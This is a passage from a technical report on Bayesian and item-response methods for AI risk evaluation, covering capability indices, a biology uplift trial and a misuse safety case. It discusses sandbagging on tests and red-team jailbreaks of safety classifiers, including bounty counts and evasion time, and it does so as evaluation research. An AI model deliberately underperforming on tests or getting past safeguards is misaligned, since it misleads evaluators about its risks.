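where n is the total number of runs, m is the number per task, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. If ρ is 0.8 (an invented value), ten runs of each of 165 tasks are worth about 201 independent runs, not 1,650. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is then 3.5 percentage points instead of 1.2.

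Similar prompts cause the same problem. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, group prompts that are close in meaning and fit a hierarchical model to the groups. On benchmarks that measure resistance to adversarial attacks, their method reduced the average error of the estimates by 4% to 73%. If the 520 clean prompts in Kaur's calculation were variations on a few dozen requests, they would be much weaker evidence of safety.

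### The HiBayES framework

HiBayES uses hierarchical models to deal with these problems. Its levels follow the structure of the tests: repeated runs belong to an item, items to a subdomain such as data science, and subdomains to a domain such as coding. For the two domains in the Claude example, the model is

correctⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ)

logit(pⱼ) = domainⱼ

domainⱼ ~ Normal(μ, σ_domain)

where nⱼ is the number of items in domain j, pⱼ is the success rate and logit(p) is the log odds. The shared mean μ equals μ_overall + σ_overall × z, and both μ_overall and z have normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The two standard deviations have half-normal priors, which are normal distributions cut off at zero, with a scale of 0.5 for σ_overall and 0.1 for σ_domain.

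The resulting 95% credible intervals are 44% to 49% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning. The estimate of overall performance lies midway between the two domains, regardless of how many items each has, and its interval spans both.

The prior on σ_domain is stricter than it looks. If σ_domain were 0.1, the log odds for two domains would usually differ by less than 0.3, but here they differ by about 1.8. With more than a thousand items in each domain, the data easily overrode the prior. With only ten items, a success rate near 50% and σ_domain at 0.1, partial pooling would give a domain's own result only about 2% of the weight. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the framework for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, which is where such a prior matters most. They advise analysts to simulate data from their priors first to see whether the results look plausible.

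For GAIA, they gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a Beta(pφ, (1−p)φ) distribution. When φ is small, most of these rates are close to 0 or 1, as in the data. The correlation between runs of one task is 1/(1+φ), so the 0.8 used above corresponds to a φ of 0.25. This model predicted the results better than one without separate rates. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* also supports the approach. It compares hierarchical Bayesian models with resampling whole clusters of results. The Bayesian estimates of how much reasoning effort helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

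The framework's rule for judging two systems equivalent is less convincing. Luettgau and colleagues treat two systems as equivalent if one system's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's. Suppose an old system's interval is 47% to 53%, and a new system succeeds on 6 of 10 tasks. With a uniform prior, the new system's interval is about 31% to 83%, which contains the old one. The two would count as equivalent, although the new system might be far more capable. A safer test would be whether the posterior distribution of the difference lies within a margin too small to matter.

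### Separating capability from difficulty

If a system scores 84% on reasoning and 47% on coding, it could be better at reasoning, or the reasoning questions could have been easier. Latent-trait models, also called item response models, separate the two explanations. Psychometricians developed them to compare students who had sat different exams. The trait is called "latent" because analysts can't observe it directly and have to infer it from the answers.

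Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply this idea to whole benchmarks. Their equation is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of AI system m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how quickly the score changes with capability around that point.

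Their data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. Systems tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare the rest. If the same systems score much lower on one benchmark than on another, the first must be harder, and a system tested on only one of the two can then be placed on the same scale as the others.

The scale is arbitrary, because adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1.

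They choose the values that minimise the squared errors plus a penalty on large values. The penalty works like a normal prior centred on zero, but the fit isn't Bayesian because it gives a single best estimate for each quantity, with no posterior distribution. Their error bars aren't credible intervals, since they show how far each estimate can move before the fitting error rises by 5%.

The research organisation Epoch AI, where most of these researchers work, publishes an index from the same equation, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The current version is Bayesian. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, capability and difficulty have wide uniform priors, and the slopes have a hierarchical prior whose spread comes from the data. The likelihood for each score is a beta distribution with its mean given by the equation and a standard deviation of

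2σ_b × √(μ(1−μ))

where μ is the expected score and σ_b is the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%. Epoch AI reports the posterior mean for each system with a 90% credible interval. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so these two systems have no uncertainty on it and the intervals for all others are relative to them.

### Two benchmarks and one capability

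Suppose a system takes two invented cyber benchmarks whose difficulty and slope are already known. Rearranging the equation gives the capability that each score implies:

C = D + logit(score)/α

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | Score | Implied capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 140 | 0.10 | 73% | 149.9 |
| Harder | 155 | 0.15 | 32% | 150.0 |

A system's scores of 73% on the easier benchmark and 32% on the harder one both imply a capability of about 150. A second system that took only the easier benchmark and scored 65% would have a higher average than the first system's 52.5%, but a lower implied capability of 146.

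Real scores rarely agree this well. If the first system had scored 40% on the harder benchmark, that score would imply a capability of 152.3. To combine this with 149.9, the analyst can weight each value by its precision, which under Epoch AI's noise formula is approximately

α² × μ(1−μ) / (4σ_b²)

If σ_b is 0.05 for both benchmarks, the harder one gets 73% of the weight because its slope is steeper. The combined estimate is 151.7, with a standard deviation of about 1.2. This calculation treats the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes as exact. Epoch AI's model estimates them together with the capabilities, so its intervals also allow for errors in them.

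### Saturated benchmarks

The precision formula contains the factor μ(1−μ), which approaches zero as the expected score μ approaches 100%. A saturated benchmark, on which systems score close to the maximum, therefore provides very little information about their capability.

If the easier benchmark has 40 tasks and a new system solves 39, the implied capability is 177. If it solves all 40, the formula gives infinity. Mistakes in the tasks make the estimate too low. If 5% of the tasks have wrong answer keys, even a perfect system scores 95%, which the formula converts to a capability of only 169.

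It is better to treat a perfect score as censored evidence, which indicates that the true value lies beyond the benchmark's range. If the tasks are independent and equally difficult, the likelihood of 40 successes is p⁴⁰, where p is the expected score at capability C. This likelihood is 5% at a capability of 166 and rises towards 100% as capability increases. A perfect score is therefore strong evidence against low capability but hardly distinguishes 200 from 300.

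The analyst's conclusions about high values therefore depend on the prior. With a normal prior for capability with mean 150 and standard deviation 10, the perfect score gives a posterior mean of about 171 and a 95% credible interval of 160 to 183. With a prior standard deviation of 20, the mean is about 183 and the interval is 165 to 207. The wider prior raises the lower end by 5 points and the upper end by 24.

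Epoch AI clips scores to between 0.1% and 99.9% and then treats them as ordinary measurements, with no censoring term described. Under its beta likelihood, a clipped score of 99.9% is evidence against extremely high capability, because a system that capable should have scored even closer to 100%. To limit such problems, Epoch AI includes a system only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

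Scores near zero provide only an upper bound on capability. They also make a benchmark's difficulty hard to estimate. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few systems had done well on them.

### What a general index leaves out

Developers have begun to use such indices in risk evaluations. Anthropic used one for Claude Mythos Preview, according to third-party notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Some evidence supports using a general index as a summary. Ho and colleagues found that their capability values explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of AI systems' time horizons, which measure how long people need for the tasks a system can complete.

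But a risk model needs an estimate of the skill that a particular attack requires. Of the 38 benchmarks, only Cybench is specifically about cybersecurity, so a system could be unusually good at hacking without its general score rising much. Ho and colleagues found similar specialisation in Claude models, which did better than predicted on a software-engineering benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Epoch AI also warns that specialised systems may get a low index score despite being very capable in their own domain.

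Even a single domain may involve more than one ability. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) argues that planning consists of two abilities. Latent-trait models of cyber or biology evaluations are hard to find, and the closest example is *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), which fits separate models for knowledge and reasoning to three AI systems in eight scientific environments. That paper doesn't test dangerous capabilities, but a model of biological risk could separate answering questions from laboratory work in the same way.

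Scores also depend on elicitation, meaning how well the testers bring out what a system can do. In the GAIA tests, more reasoning effort improved the results of OpenAI's o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but improved those of OpenAI's o1 only on easy and medium tasks. Ho and colleagues left out systems whose scaffold, the software that gives an AI system tools and organises its work, was built for a particular benchmark. This is sensible for comparing systems in general, but an attacker may well build a scaffold for one specific attack, so the index could understate the risk.

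Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's answers in the training data, has the opposite effect. Ho and colleagues looked for a related problem by comparing benchmarks whose results AI companies had published with benchmarks whose results they hadn't. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the published ones, or about two and a half months of progress at the usual rate, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring about the index as a whole, but it is only weak evidence about any single benchmark, and the comparison could not detect contamination that affected both groups equally.

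A system might also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. If it did so on every benchmark, the scores would still fit the equation, but the estimated capability would be too low. If it did so only on cyber benchmarks, it would look like a system that is weak at cybersecurity. Luettgau and colleagues mention that a hierarchical model can estimate the effect of sandbagging by comparing different test conditions. However, this requires at least one condition in which the system does not sandbag.

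### A capability node in the risk model

In the cyber models by Murray and colleagues, each risk parameter depends on one benchmark. Using several would multiply the questions experts have to answer. Three benchmarks with five score levels each would give them 125 combinations to judge, including many that no real system would produce.

A latent capability node avoids this. It extends the earlier three-node network, with arrows from an unobserved capability θ to every benchmark score as well as to the attack step. The scores s₁ to s_k update θ together:

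p(θ | s₁, …, s_k) ∝ p(θ) × p(s₁ | θ) × … × p(s_k | θ)

The step's chance of success is then an average over the plausible values of θ:

p(success | scores) = ∫ p(success | θ) × p(θ | scores) dθ

The experts judge the step at perhaps five values of θ, however many benchmarks there are. Adding a benchmark doesn't require asking them more questions, because the analyst can estimate its difficulty and slope from the scores of systems already on the scale. An expert can't interpret a capability of 150 by itself, but the analyst can describe it with examples of tasks that a system at that level solves half the time.

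To continue the invented example, suppose the experts put δ, the uplift in log odds, at 0.4 for a capability of 140, 0.9 for 150 and 1.4 for 160. They attach a standard deviation of 0.8 to each judgement. These values lie on the line

δ = 0.9 + 0.05 × (θ − 150)

For the system with an estimated capability of 151.7, δ is about 1.0. Its standard deviation is √(0.8² + (0.05 × 1.2)²), or about 0.80, so the benchmarks and the experts together produce the same prior as in the earlier worked example. Uncertainty about the system's capability contributes less than 1% of the variance. The rest comes from the experts' uncertainty about how that capability affects attackers, which further benchmarks would not reduce.

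The capability estimate matters more when the benchmark is saturated. For the system that solved all 40 tasks, the posterior means of 171 and 183 give a δ of 1.95 or 2.55. From a baseline of 10%, these correspond to success rates of about 44% and 59%, which differ only because the priors have different widths. Both posterior means are also above 160, the highest capability the experts considered, so the analyst would be extending the line without expert judgement to support it.

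A general index can serve as a parent of the cyber node. If general capability is exactly 150, and cyber capability varies around it with a standard deviation of 5, then cyber capability probably lies between 140 and 160. The central estimate of the step's success rate could then be from 14% to 31%, before adding the experts' uncertainty. Results on cyber benchmarks would narrow this range.

Multiplying the likelihoods is only valid if the scores are independent once θ is known. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) lists this among the conditions for an ability estimate, along with items working the same way for different groups of test-takers. Two cyber benchmarks with similar tasks and the same testing software would violate independence and make the posterior for θ too narrow. Ho and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their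 model, where splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. An analyst can reduce the problem by adding a shared error term for related benchmarks.

Uplift trials on several AI systems would do more to narrow the estimate of δ, because each would provide a measured point on the line relating capability to uplift. Luettgau and colleagues suggest using hierarchical models to predict uplift and red-team results from automated tests, but leave this for future work.

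## A laboratory trial of AI help for novices and its Bayesian analysis

In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, it was still unclear whether such scores meant that a beginner with AI could do laboratory work that would otherwise be out of reach. In summer 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in the largest uplift trial in biology so far, a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They found no significant difference in the main outcome, but a Bayesian analysis they added afterwards puts the uplift at about 1.4 times per task.

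### How the trial worked

The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. About 81% were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used harmless materials.

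Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before an independent statistician randomly assigned them to groups, separately for the morning and afternoon sessions. The 76 people in the internet group could use search engines, videos and textbooks and read forums, but the team blocked AI tools and messaging. The 77 people in the AI group had the same resources plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group it came from.

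The researchers registered the primary outcome in advance as completion of three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Success at individual tasks was a secondary outcome. They chose the sample size by assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. They later switched to a statistical test suited to small counts and lowered the success threshold for virus production. They didn't yet know who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen these changes to favour one group.

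### Results of the planned analysis

Only nine people completed the core sequence, four with AI and five without. The table shows the results for everyone who was randomised. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it.

| Outcome | AI group | Internet group | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | P (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.76 |
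| Pipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.06 |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.19 |
| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.29 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, including two of the three core ones, yet fewer of its members completed all three because its successes were less concentrated in the same people. In the internet group, five of the nine people who succeeded at virus production also completed the other two core tasks, compared with four of 14 in the AI group. With numbers this small, this difference could easily be due to chance.

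The best evidence of uplift is for cell culture. The AI group finished it about six days earlier on average (P = 0.02) and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it (P = 0.025). But that comparison leaves out 25 randomised participants, and the researchers tested several outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons, so one result at this significance level is weak evidence.

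More people in the AI group also got through the early stages of the work. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into smaller steps and found that the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps they monitored. These results are far from independent, since anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four.

The researchers analysed this progress with an ordinal model, which treats a person's furthest step as an ordered outcome and assumes that AI multiplies the odds of passing every step by the same factor. The probability that this factor exceeds 1 ranged from 81% to 96% across the tasks. The assumption of a constant factor is doubtful for cloning, where the AI group was ahead at every step except the last. The last step matters most for a risk model because an unfinished attack usually does no harm. The early lead would matter more for attackers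 who had much longer than eight weeks.

### The model and its levels

The post-hoc analysis uses all 765 outcomes, one for each participant on each task, in a hierarchical model. Hong and colleagues describe the model in words, and in symbols it amounts to

logit(pᵢⱼ) = αⱼ + βⱼ × AIᵢ + uᵢ

αⱼ ~ Normal(α, σ_α)

βⱼ ~ Normal(β, σ_β)

uᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ_u)

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that participant i succeeds at task j, and AIᵢ is 1 for the AI group and 0 for the internet group. The intercept αⱼ reflects how easy the task is. The effect βⱼ is the uplift on that task in log odds, like δ in the worked example, and uᵢ is the participant's general skill.

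The model needs the skill term uᵢ because the same people attempted several tasks. At least 6.6% of the internet group succeeded at both cloning and virus production, compared with the roughly 2% expected if success at one were independent of success at the other. Three successes by one able person are weaker evidence about AI than successes by three different people, but a model without uᵢ would weight them equally.

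The task level pools the evidence about uplift, and a rough version of the calculation can be done by hand. Taking the log odds ratio for each task from its success counts and weighting these by precision gives a combined odds ratio of 1.40, with a 95% interval of 0.97 to 2.03. Cell culture gets 32% of the weight, and RNA measurement, with only 13 successes in total, gets 10%. The interval is too narrow because the calculation ignores the skill term and assumes the same uplift on every task.

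The full model lets the uplift vary across tasks, and σ_β sets how much. For cloning, the observed log odds ratio is −0.20, with a standard error of 0.43, while the average across tasks is 0.34. If σ_β were 0.3, the cloning result would get a third of the weight in the estimate for cloning, and the estimated odds ratio would be 1.18. If σ_β were 1, it would get 84% of the weight and the estimated odds ratio would be 0.89. So whether AI appears to help or hinder at cloning depends on σ_β. Five tasks are too few to estimate σ_β precisely, so its prior has a large influence, as with τ in the worked example.

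Hong and colleagues call their priors "weakly informative", which means the priors rule out absurd values and the data otherwise determine the estimate. The paper doesn't give the priors' numerical values, but the analysis code is public. Anyone reusing the estimate should rerun the code with narrower and wider priors on σ_β.

### From log odds to 1.4 times

The researchers fitted the model by simulation, which produced 4,000 sets of plausible parameter values. For each set, they predicted success with and without AI and took the ratio. For the "typical" task, they drew a new task and new participants from the shared distributions instead of using those in the trial. The resulting risk ratios have a mean of 1.42 and a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and 85.5% of them are above 1. The interval includes the variation between tasks as well as uncertainty about the average, so it is the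 appropriate one for a risk model whose steps were not among the five tasks in the trial.

For the core sequence, the same model gives 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), even though the observed ratio was 0.79, because the evidence from the individual tasks outweighs the nine completions. This estimate is also a reason not to multiply the typical uplift over several steps. Three steps at 1.42 would give a ratio of 2.9, more than double the model's estimate for the three core tasks. This is probably partly because most people who complete a whole sequence are skilled enough to have a good chance at each step anyway, so AI has less room to help them.

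Hong and colleagues chose between four versions of the model by cross-validation, which scores each version on how well it predicts outcomes left out of the fitting. Adding participant skill improved the score by more than 50 points on the log scale, which strongly supports including it. Partial pooling across tasks improved the score by less than 2 points over estimating each task separately, so the trial hardly distinguishes between those two approaches. The four versions gave similar pooled estimates but differed more on individual tasks, so the pooled figure of 1.4 depends less on the choice of version than the estimate for cloning or any other single task.

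### Why the two results are compatible

The primary test compares how many people in each group completed the whole sequence. Only nine people did, four of them in the AI group, which is too few to estimate uplift precisely. Given nine completions, the probability of this split is about 24% if AI makes no difference, 18% if it multiplies the completion rate by 1.4, and 10% if it doubles the rate. An analyst who started with even odds between no effect and a doubling would then assign no effect a probability of only 71%.

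The researchers' own calculation supports this. At the completion rate observed in the internet group, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed had expected completion rates of 12% and 27%, so the tasks were much harder than expected.

The Bayesian estimate is more precise because it draws on 279 successes at individual tasks instead of nine complete sequences. But it requires an extra assumption, that the effects on different tasks are related. Someone who thinks that AI's help with pipetting has no bearing on its help with cloning should not accept the pooled figure.

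Even with that assumption, the interval of 0.74 to 2.62 leaves a probability of about 15% that AI makes no difference or makes things worse, so it doesn't prove uplift. It doesn't support "no uplift" either, because that claim requires showing that the effect is probably too small to matter. A lognormal distribution with the same 95% interval puts only about 33% of the probability between 0.8 and 1.25, and about 13% above 2. A developer who would add safeguards if uplift exceeded 2 can conclude that this is fairly unlikely, but not that it can be ignored.

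Hong and colleagues say their upper limit excludes effects larger than 2.6-fold. That is a little strong, because there is still a 2.5% chance of a larger effect under their model, and that figure assumes the model is correct.

### Novices working at a computer

The fourfold gain in accuracy on biosecurity knowledge tasks mentioned earlier comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave novices eight sets of difficult problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47 people with science backgrounds who could program did the longer coding tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each of these 47 to work either with or without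 AI, usually on a single task.

Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with an expert baseline, they also beat experts who worked without AI, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI systems alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests the novices were not using them as well as they could have.

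Only ten novices did the written questions in this study, which is a small sample however many questions they answered. A few participants found test questions posted in full online, and every participant knew when they had AI. But none of these problems seems likely to produce a fourfold gain by itself.

The intervals from the two studies don't overlap. Assuming both measured the same uplift, the conflict check from the worked example gives a p-value of about 0.007. A precision-weighted average of the two would put the uplift at 2.8 times, with an interval of 1.9 to 4.1, but that wouldn't describe either kind of task.

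The most plausible explanation is that the studies measured different things. A written test requires only answers, which a language model can supply directly, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it to the model, judge whether the advice makes sense and carry it out by hand. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI system, perhaps because a video shows how to do something.

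The scale of measurement also explains some of the gap. Pipetting had a baseline success rate of 78%, so help could raise it by a factor of at most 1.29. For cell culture, with a baseline of 55%, the limit was 1.81. However, cloning, virus production and RNA measurement all had baselines below 20%, which left ample room for a fourfold gain, and no gain that large appeared.

A Bayesian network can use both results by giving knowledge and hands-on work separate nodes. The computer-based study would inform the steps of finding or interpreting information, and the laboratory trial would inform the physical steps. An arrow from the knowledge node to the hands-on node would allow better advice to improve the practical work, by an amount that neither study measured.

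### Using the estimate in another risk model

An analyst who wants to reuse the 1.42 at other baselines should first convert it to log odds. At the 10% baseline of the worked example, it corresponds to a δ of about 0.40, with a range of −0.33 to 1.16. The analyst still has to assume that uplift on the new step resembles uplift on the trial's five tasks.

Hong and colleagues decided to pool the tasks after seeing the low completion rates. This is also a concern, because a team choosing its method at that point may, even unintentionally, pick one that gives a more interesting answer. They openly report the analysis as post-hoc, and a simple check is reassuring. Repeating the hand calculation with only the three core tasks, which the team had singled out in advance, leaves the odds ratio at 1.40, so the central estimate does not depend on including the two tasks at either end. The interval widens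 to between 0.89 and 2.20.

The benign tasks differ from an attack in ways that affect both the baseline and the uplift. The researchers provided an equipped laboratory, and participants did not have to acquire materials or combine the tasks into one process. Real attackers would therefore succeed less often than participants did, unless they had more time. Participants also used models without safety classifiers, so they may have had more help than a public system would give. The difference may be small, because about 90% of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite safeguards.

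The trial offers almost no evidence about people other than novices. It found no sign that prior biology experience changed the uplift on cell culture, but the estimate was very imprecise and nobody in the trial had much experience. Hong and colleagues think experts may benefit more because they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, but novices showed more uplift in the cyber trial by Aguirre and colleagues. A risk model for trained biologists would need its own trial or a wide prior.

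Practice with AI might also affect results. Participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at cell culture, with an odds ratio of 1.39 per standard deviation of use (0.71 to 2.73). But participants chose how much to use the models, and those who struggled may have asked for more help, so this comparison cannot show what better training would achieve.

Newer systems are the strongest reason to expect a larger effect today. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reanalysed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They focused on how participants chose the materials and method for the cloning task, which could be done entirely at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 members of the AI group as choosing the right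 materials. Of these, 12 (21%) completed the task, which made the manual work look like the main obstacle.

However, many of those 56 had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt, so the success rate for the manual work could be as high as 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the low uplift to bad advice from the models. They found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle poorly written questions better.

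As a rough calculation, if all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had chosen correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the group would have completed the cloning task. That 32% success rate, compared with 18% in the internet group, would raise the risk ratio from 0.85 to about 1.75. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose wrongly may also have been less skilled at the manual work. Still, a risk ratio below 1 for mid-2025 systems is compatible with substantial uplift from their successors on the same task.

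Nobody has measured that uplift in a comparable trial, so the analyst must widen the estimate by judgement, as in the bias adjustment of the worked example. Suppose the analyst expects newer systems to add 0.3 to the logarithm of the risk ratio and assigns a standard deviation of 0.5 to all the differences between the trial and the new setting. The central estimate then rises from about 1.4 to 1.9, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 6.0. The 0.3 and 0.5 are invented, but with any reasonable choice the upper limit of 2.6 would no longer be reassuring.

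The direction of the overall correction is also uncertain. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by one of the trial's senior authors, acknowledges that such trials might overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects. It recommends running them every six months, which would replace some of this guesswork with data.

A measured uplift would also not raise the chance of an attack by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with only a twofold increase in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

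## From red-team effort to expected harm in a misuse safety case

Participants in the laboratory trial used models without safety classifiers, but attackers using a public system must first get past such safeguards. That takes time, and some will give up. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) converts that time into an estimate of harm. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. This one is for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant would help novices cause large-scale harm without safeguards. The researchers undertook the exercise because developers need to know how strong safeguards must be for a given level of risk, according to *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where several of them work.

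### Three levels of risk

The model estimates expected annual harm without the assistant, with an unsafeguarded assistant and with a safeguarded one. In each case

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage per success. The density f(t) describes how long actors are willing to spend on an attempt, and p(t) is the probability that an attempt of length t succeeds. Only p(t) differs between the three cases. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with none. (The paper's formula for the risk without an assistant contains the curve for the unsafeguarded one, apparently a misprint.)

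Safeguards enter the model as a delay:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of harmful requests the assistant has fulfilled, Q is the number a novice would make per month without safeguards, and E(r) is the total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. Suppose a novice would make 60 requests in one month without safeguards, and evading the safeguards for those requests adds another month. The novice then has the same chance of success after two months with safeguards as after one month without them.

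Of the model's seven inputs, only E(r) comes from red-teaming. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the time actors will spend and the success rate without AI. They also estimate Q and the success rate with an unsafeguarded assistant, for which they can draw on capability tests.

To measure E(r), testers work through a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative. Each answer gets a score from 0 for no help to 1 for as much help as the unsafeguarded assistant would give. Plotting requests fulfilled against hours spent gives one curve per tester. Repeated account bans would interrupt the work, so testers keep their accounts and receive a time penalty based on a separate test of how long it takes to get around a ban. The developer extrapolates the curves beyond the hours tested, so even this input is partly a judgement.

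### An example with numbers

In this invented example, actors make 100 attempts a year, and each success does $100 million of damage. Safeguards double the time every request takes.

| Time the actor will spend | Share of actors | Success without AI | Success, unsafeguarded | Success, safeguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 2 months | 30% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 4 months | 15% | 0.6% | 4% | 1% |
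| 8 months | 5% | 1.8% | 10% | 4% |

Weighting each success rate by the share of actors gives average rates of 0.21%, 1.5% and 0.41%. Expected annual harm is therefore $21 million without the assistant, $150 million with the unsafeguarded one and $41 million with the safeguarded one. The safeguards reduce the uplift from $129 million to $20 million.

The result depends heavily on the few people who would persist longest. The 5% who would spend eight months account for about half of the harm that remains with safeguards. If they were 10% of actors and the one-month group were 45%, the uplift would be $31 million. Red-team results provide no evidence about what share of actors would persist for eight months.

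The shape of E(r) also matters. A universal jailbreak gets past the safeguards for most or all harmful requests in a domain, so the attacker has to find it only once. If finding one took a month and later requests took no extra time, the first 60 requests would still take two months, as in the table. But by linear interpolation between the table's rows, harm would be $86 million and the uplift $65 million, more than three times as much. A developer therefore needs the whole curve, because it can't tell these cases apart from the time to the first few successes.

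Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and say that some are false but all can be made conservative. One assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed. If the safeguarded assistant attracted 20% more attempts in the example, the uplift would rise from $20 million to $28 million. Another is that novices keep making the same requests however long evasion takes. With very strong safeguards, the equation therefore gives a lower success rate than novices would have without AI, and so a negative uplift. Real actors could stop using the assistant, so an analyst should not let p_post(t) fall below the success rate without AI.

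### If the safeguards fail after release

Many more people try to defeat safeguards after release than before it, and some of them publish what they find. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep red-teaming during deployment and fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month of a warning. To check whether a month is fast enough, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation in which novices start attempts at random times and a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices still needed time to finish their attempts.

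The three-month figure results from the example's parameters, and Clymer and colleagues say the one-month response time is arbitrary. The simulation also assumes that a public jailbreak doesn't increase the number of attempts, which seems optimistic. A month would be too slow for a type of harm that takes only a few days to carry out, and they leave such cases as an open problem. They call the overall model a toy model with very uncertain parameters, but argue that an uncertain model is usually more helpful than none.

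### What a red-team count means

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports unusually detailed red-team results for four versions of Anthropic's safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Testers in a bounty programme tried to get answers to eight target questions. An attack counts as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets answers to more than five of them, each rated on a scoring rubric as at least half as detailed as an unsafeguarded model's. The last column below counts the attacks that got answers this detailed to all eight. The counts and rates come from the paper, and the intervals come from a standard Poisson calculation that treats queries as independent.

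| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries (95% interval) | All eight answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 (0.010–0.032) | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 (0.001–0.032) | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 (0.003–0.021) | 0 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 (0.0001–0.028) | 0 |

The production system has the lowest rate, but its interval includes every other system's rate. Even finding no universal jailbreak is weak evidence of improvement, because at the last generation's rate of four in 695,000 queries, testers would find none in 198,000 queries about 32% of the time. The systems also protected different models, and the bounty and questions changed between some of the tests.

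If n independent attempts all fail, the success rate p could still be above zero. The probability of n failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 198,000 attempts, the limit is about 1.5 successes per 100,000. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior gets almost the same limit.

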